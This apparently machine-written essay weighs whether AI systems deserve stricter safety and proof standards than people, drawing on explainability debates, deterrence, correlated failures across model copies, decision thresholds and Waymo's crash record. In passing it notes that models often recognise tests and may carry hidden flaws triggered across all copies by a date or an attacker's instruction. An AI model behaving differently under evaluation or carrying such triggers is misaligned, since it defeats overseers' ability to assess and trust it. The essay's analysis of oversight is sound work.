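*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by John Zerilli and three colleagues (2019), argues that critics expect too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how well people can explain their own. A loan officer may cite a low income when refusing an applicant, perhaps without realizing that the applicant's scruffy clothes mattered more. We normally accept the stated reason without asking what happened in the officer's brain.

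Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should only have to give the kind of explanation a person would give, for instance that the applicant would have got the loan with a smaller debt. They support a right to an explanation but object to rules that require a view of the system's internal workings, because a regulator might then reject the more accurate of two systems for being harder to inspect. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) agrees and adds that people are skilled at glossing over their true reasons.

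Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022 with two arguments. The first is that engineers can inspect and change a machine's design, as nobody can with a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after its control software pushed the nose down. The design relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. That explanation can help engineers prevent the next crash, but saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would not.

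Second, they argue that some systems can't be accurately explained in everyday terms. An image classifier may depend on a mathematical combination of pixels that matches no human concept. Any plain-language account of its decision is then an approximation, and its accuracy is hard to check.

The aircraft example is weaker evidence than it seems, because programmers wrote that software's rules by hand. A language model learns its behaviour in training, so its developer may be unable to trace a failure to a cause as simple as the aircraft's faulty sensor. But researchers can now measure and alter a model's activations, which makes the claim that algorithms are easier to inspect than people stronger than it was in 2022.

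Another difference, according to the philosopher Uwe Peters, is that people who give a reason also commit themselves to acting on it. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience will face criticism for hiring an equally inexperienced one the next day. In one set of experiments, researchers asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for reasons. Most people defended a choice they had not made, which supports Zerilli and colleagues' low opinion of human explanations. But when they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended, so their inaccurate explanations still helped to predict their behaviour. A model's explanations may not be as useful for prediction, since models' descriptions of their own personalities have been poor guides to how they behave.

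Medicine has a parallel dispute. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) calls it a double standard to say that doctors must warn patients about the risks of algorithmic bias, since doctors have biases too. Some critics reply that algorithms are riskier because users trust them too readily. If so, a hospital needs to test how doctors perform with the algorithm, as well as how the algorithm performs alone.

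### Predicting strangers

Even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, the hidden parts of their thinking may differ. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that the hidden part of human thinking is fairly stable, similar from person to person, and mostly safe, while AI systems vary more and change faster. Hill's example is the fear that an AI might carry out an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do.

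Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November after robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An examiner rarely needs to ask whether a learner driver would wait when a police officer tells them to, because nearly every adult understands this. A driving test can be short because the examiner already knows a great deal about people.

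Hill's argument is less persuasive for roles in which a few unusual people do most of the harm. The Germanwings co-pilot and the spy Ana Montes had the same human background as everyone else, and their colleagues still failed to predict what they would do. Hill also accepts that the difference could disappear if people had spent a long time observing a single kind of AI that changed slowly. An agency could move in that direction by keeping one version of a model for years, but that version would soon be outdated.

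### Deterrence and accountability

The threat of punishment deters some people whom vetting would otherwise have to screen out. Suppose 1 employee in 100 would embezzle if certain of getting away with it, and the risk of prison cuts this to 1 in 1,000. An AI system that does not respond to that risk would be equally safe only if its chance of embezzling were 1 in 1,000 without any deterrent. Holding both to the same level of safety would therefore require the AI's undeterred tendency to embezzle to be a tenth of the employees'.

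The gap is smaller in roles where punishment has little effect on people either. It does not deter a suicidal pilot, and it may not deter a spy who acts out of conviction and expects never to be caught.

Punishment also gives victims someone to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a losing party can appeal against a judge's decision and that judges can answer for misconduct, but raises the question of what happens when an AI that arbitrates a business dispute makes a flawed ruling. A contract could allow an appeal to a human court, but it could not make the AI answer for misconduct. Martin and Mercer add that there is no agreement on who should be accountable in an AI's place, for example when an autonomous vehicle crashes.

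If the law holds the developer responsible, a large enough penalty can deter the people who build the system. Only a penalty of more than $10 million would deter a company that saves $5 million by skipping a safety check and has a 50% chance of being caught. The state AI laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, although lawsuits could cost a company far more.

### One model in 10,000 posts

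An employer can fill thousands of posts with copies of one model. Suppose an agency has 10,000 officers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying it. It should expect about 10 betrayals, and the number will nearly always fall between 4 and 17. Now suppose one AI model fills all 10,000 posts and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy fail. The expected number of failures is still 10, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance of none and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10,000 at once.

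Whether this matters depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. The table gives the expected harm in invented units.

| How harm grows | 10,000 officers | One model in 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for each failure | 10 | 10 |
| The square of the number of failures | 110 | 100,000 |
| 1 million units if at least 100 fail, otherwise none | Almost 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 units if anyone fails, however many do | 1,000 | 1 |

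Scale is a very good reason for a stricter standard in the second and third rows, but not in the first. Harm grows faster than the number of failures when the failures overwhelm whatever would normally contain them. An electricity grid can cope if ten reactor operators make serious mistakes at different plants in different months, but perhaps not if every operator makes the same mistake on the same afternoon. To match the officers in the second row, the model's chance of having the flaw would have to be about 1 in 900,000.

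The model does better in the last row. If all 10,000 officers know the same secret, there will almost certainly be at least one traitor, which is enough to reveal it, whereas the single model will probably keep it.

The table exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because officers are not fully independent, as the cheating at Malmstrom showed. It also implies that a flaw in every copy makes every copy fail, which is often untrue. One example is Waymo's earlier recall in June 2026. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that all of the almost 4,000 recalled cars had the fault, according to the US road safety regulator. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the fault led to several incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, in which cars drove past ramp-closure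 signs and into freeway construction zones.

Every car in the fleet had the fault, but it appeared only when a car came to a closed section of freeway. A company can discover such a fault after a few incidents and then correct every car, which nobody could do for 4,000 human drivers with the same bad habit. The correction may be incomplete, since the November recall also involved closed freeway lanes. Still, a flaw that appears one case at a time may do less harm in a model than the same average failure rate would among people. The case for a stricter standard rests on flaws that stay hidden until something triggers them in every copy at once, such as a certain date, an attacker's instruction or a shared crisis.

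An agency could reduce this risk by using several models, but different models often make the same mistakes.

An AI's speed can also multiply the harm from a fault. If supervisors take an hour to notice the fault, a clerk who approves 20 payments an hour will have made at most 20 bad ones, while an AI that approves 10 a second could have made 36,000. This is a better argument for limiting what the AI may do than for making it pass a harder test. A cap of 100 payments an hour would limit the damage even from a fault that no test had found, but the employer would lose much of the benefit of automation.

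### The human alternative

When an employer decides not to use an AI system, a person usually does the job instead. Opponents of a stricter standard point out that people fail too, and that employers seldom know how often. They also argue that developers can test AI in ways no person would accept, so even without a stricter standard there may be more evidence about a system than about a person. This argument is convincing for skill but less so for propensity, because models often recognise tests.

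One possible standard is that an AI system must perform no worse than people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this to a system that helps evaluate bids for contracts. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time on average, and pairs of one human and one AI 2.8 per cent of the time. The safety case also sets a fixed limit of 5 per cent, which the AI must meet however inconsistent the human reviewers are.

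The comparison is only as good as its human baseline. Two reviewers may agree because they share a prejudice, so their agreement does not show that either is right. The gap of 0.2 percentage points is also small, and an evaluator would need about 110,000 reviews of each kind to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 36,000 people die on US roads each year. Suppose self-driving cars could take over a tenth of the driving, accounting for a tenth of the deaths, and are now 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Using them would save 360 lives a year. If regulators waited five years for cars that were 80 per cent safer, about 1,800 people would die who could have lived.

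In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute, modelled many possible futures for self-driving cars. In most of them, allowing cars that were 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

The main risk of starting early is a backlash. In the example above, cars that were 80 per cent safer would save 2,880 lives a year, so a five-year ban at that stage would lead to 14,400 more deaths. If starting early raised the chance of such a ban by more than 12.5 percentage points, it would be better to wait. This concern is realistic. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

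### How safe the public wants self-driving cars to be

Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people in their survey to find them tolerable. In 2021, Azim Shariff and colleagues found one reason for such high demands. Many people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is only better than the average driver seems to them worse than driving themselves.

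People may also judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same accident. In research described in a City Journal interview, groups of people read more than 80 scenarios in which either a human or a machine acted. They judged machines especially harshly when someone was physically harmed, but sometimes judged humans more harshly when the scenario was about fairness. In *Held to a Higher Standard?*, Fisher and Howardson (2022) contrast the reaction to the one death in 2018 with the more than 35,000 deaths on US roads the year before.

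That contrast is unfair in one way, because human drivers covered far more miles. One death in a small test programme could indicate a much higher death rate per mile than 35,000 deaths in a whole country. Both the public reaction and the raw count of deaths were poor evidence about safety.

### Waymo's record by 2026

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact with their vehicles, whereas human drivers do not report about half of all crashes to the police, or about a third of those that cause injury. To make the figures comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each self-driving crash and judged whether a reasonable person would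 have reported it.

| Waymo without a driver | Crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (few miles) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |

The overall result is based on 64 Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The judgements about reporting were subjective, but mistakes in them are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Human drivers would have had about 203 reportable crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to wrongly leave out about 140 Waymo crashes to erase it.

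Several other limits matter more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that self-driving cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. The cars did not use freeways during the study, and Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from the human figures too. The comparison is therefore fair for city streets, but nobody could have used it to predict the trouble with freeway construction zones that led to the recalls. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* adds that the human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. That average is a reasonable benchmark if robotaxis replace a cross-section of drivers, but a lenient one if they mainly replace sober professionals.

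The study also provides little evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for the period. By the 3/*n* rule, 50 million miles without a fatal crash is compatible with a rate of up to 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, with roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe as people by this measure.

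Waymo's cars have now driven roughly that far. A company post in September put the total at 270 million miles (Waymo, 2026). Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, but the independent ones also suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers.

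By the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars are about three times as safe as human drivers for all crashes and five times as safe for crashes with injuries. Both figures easily meet a standard of being modestly safer. The injury figure also roughly meets the public's demand for cars that are four to five times as safe, but the figure for all crashes does not. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, concluded that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard" in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026).

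That conclusion suits cars because most road deaths happen in separate crashes, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of failures. The conclusion would change if an attacker could make every car swerve at the same moment. It also depends on knowing how many miles the cars drive, which companies do not have to publish. Waymo does so voluntarily, but IIHS lacked the mileage data to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

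### What a false alarm costs

An assessor who is unsure about a candidate has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is dangerous, *R* the cost of rejecting a harmless candidate, and *A* the cost of accepting a dangerous one. Rejecting the candidate has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*, and accepting them has an expected cost of *pA*. It is therefore better to reject when

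*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

The table applies this to three cases with invented costs.

| Candidate | Cost of a wrong rejection | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Reject if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer | $1 million | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| A model, with a short delay | $100,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A widely used model, with a long delay | $50 million | $1 billion | 1 in 21 |

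A false alarm about a person can end a career, and the investigation intrudes on their privacy. People also have a claim to due process, such as the right to know the accusation and answer it, and an employer should not be able to override that claim just because the expected benefits outweigh the harms. A model has no career to lose, and its developer can correct it and submit it again. If that causes only a short delay, it is rational to reject a model on weaker suspicion than would justify rejecting a person.

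The case for accepting more false alarms with AI is even clearer for single actions. At its sensitive threshold, the polygraph would wrongly fail about 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught, which is hard to defend. If a monitor paused 200 harmless actions by an AI agent for every disastrous one it stopped, each might take only a few minutes to check.

The third row shows that delay can do harm. Rejecting a model that many hospitals rely on could harm patients, and the threshold should then be more lenient than it is for the officer. A model in 10,000 posts also does not necessarily need a more sensitive threshold than a model in one. If the harm from accepting a bad model and the benefit lost by rejecting a good one are both 10,000 times as large, the threshold stays the same. It should fall only if the harm grows faster than the benefit.

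Resubmission can also undo the effect of a sensitive threshold. If a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of failing each test, and its developer may submit it five times with independent results, the model has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. A regulator would need to count the failed attempts, or impose waiting periods like those for reactor operators.

### Safety and proof

AI could be held to a stricter standard of safety, which limits how often a system may fail, or a stricter standard of proof, which sets how sure the assessor must be that the system meets that limit. The table shows how many independent trials without a failure each combination of the two requires.

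| Highest acceptable failure rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials | 4,600 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trials | 46,000 trials |

The standard of safety gets stricter down each column, and the standard of proof gets stricter across each row. Self-driving cars show that a modest standard of safety can come with a strict standard of proof. An official might require only that they be safer than human drivers, but gathering the evidence that they are took 50 million miles of driving. One person driving 12,500 miles a year would need 4,000 years to cover that distance, and no one requires comparable evidence from a learner driver.

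The argument from shared human background supports a stricter standard of proof for AI. Suppose a dangerous candidate has a 50 per cent chance of passing a test, and a safe one always passes. If 1 in 1,000 human applicants is dangerous, the risk for someone who passes is about 1 in 2,000. For a new kind of AI, a sceptic might reasonably start at 1 in 10, and a pass would lower the risk only to 1 in 19. The sceptic would want eight independent passes to be as confident about the AI as one pass makes them about the person. The acceptable risk is the same for both, but it takes more evidence to show that the AI meets it. Eight tests would be no better than one if the model could recognise them all as tests.

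To expect the same conduct from an AI as from a person, an assessor who cannot count on punishment to deter the AI also needs better evidence about its propensities. Scale is the main reason to demand greater safety as well as better evidence, but it applies only where many copies could fail together and the harm would grow faster than the number of failures. That may be true of AI agents that run power grids or military networks. The record of self-driving cars gives little reason to demand near-perfection in jobs where failures come one at a time and people already fail often.

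A standard of proof can also be so high that no existing method can meet it, which amounts to a ban. A ban would be acceptable for control of nuclear weapons, because people already do the job and waiting does little harm. The same standard for driving would leave the work to people, whose failures kill thousands every year.
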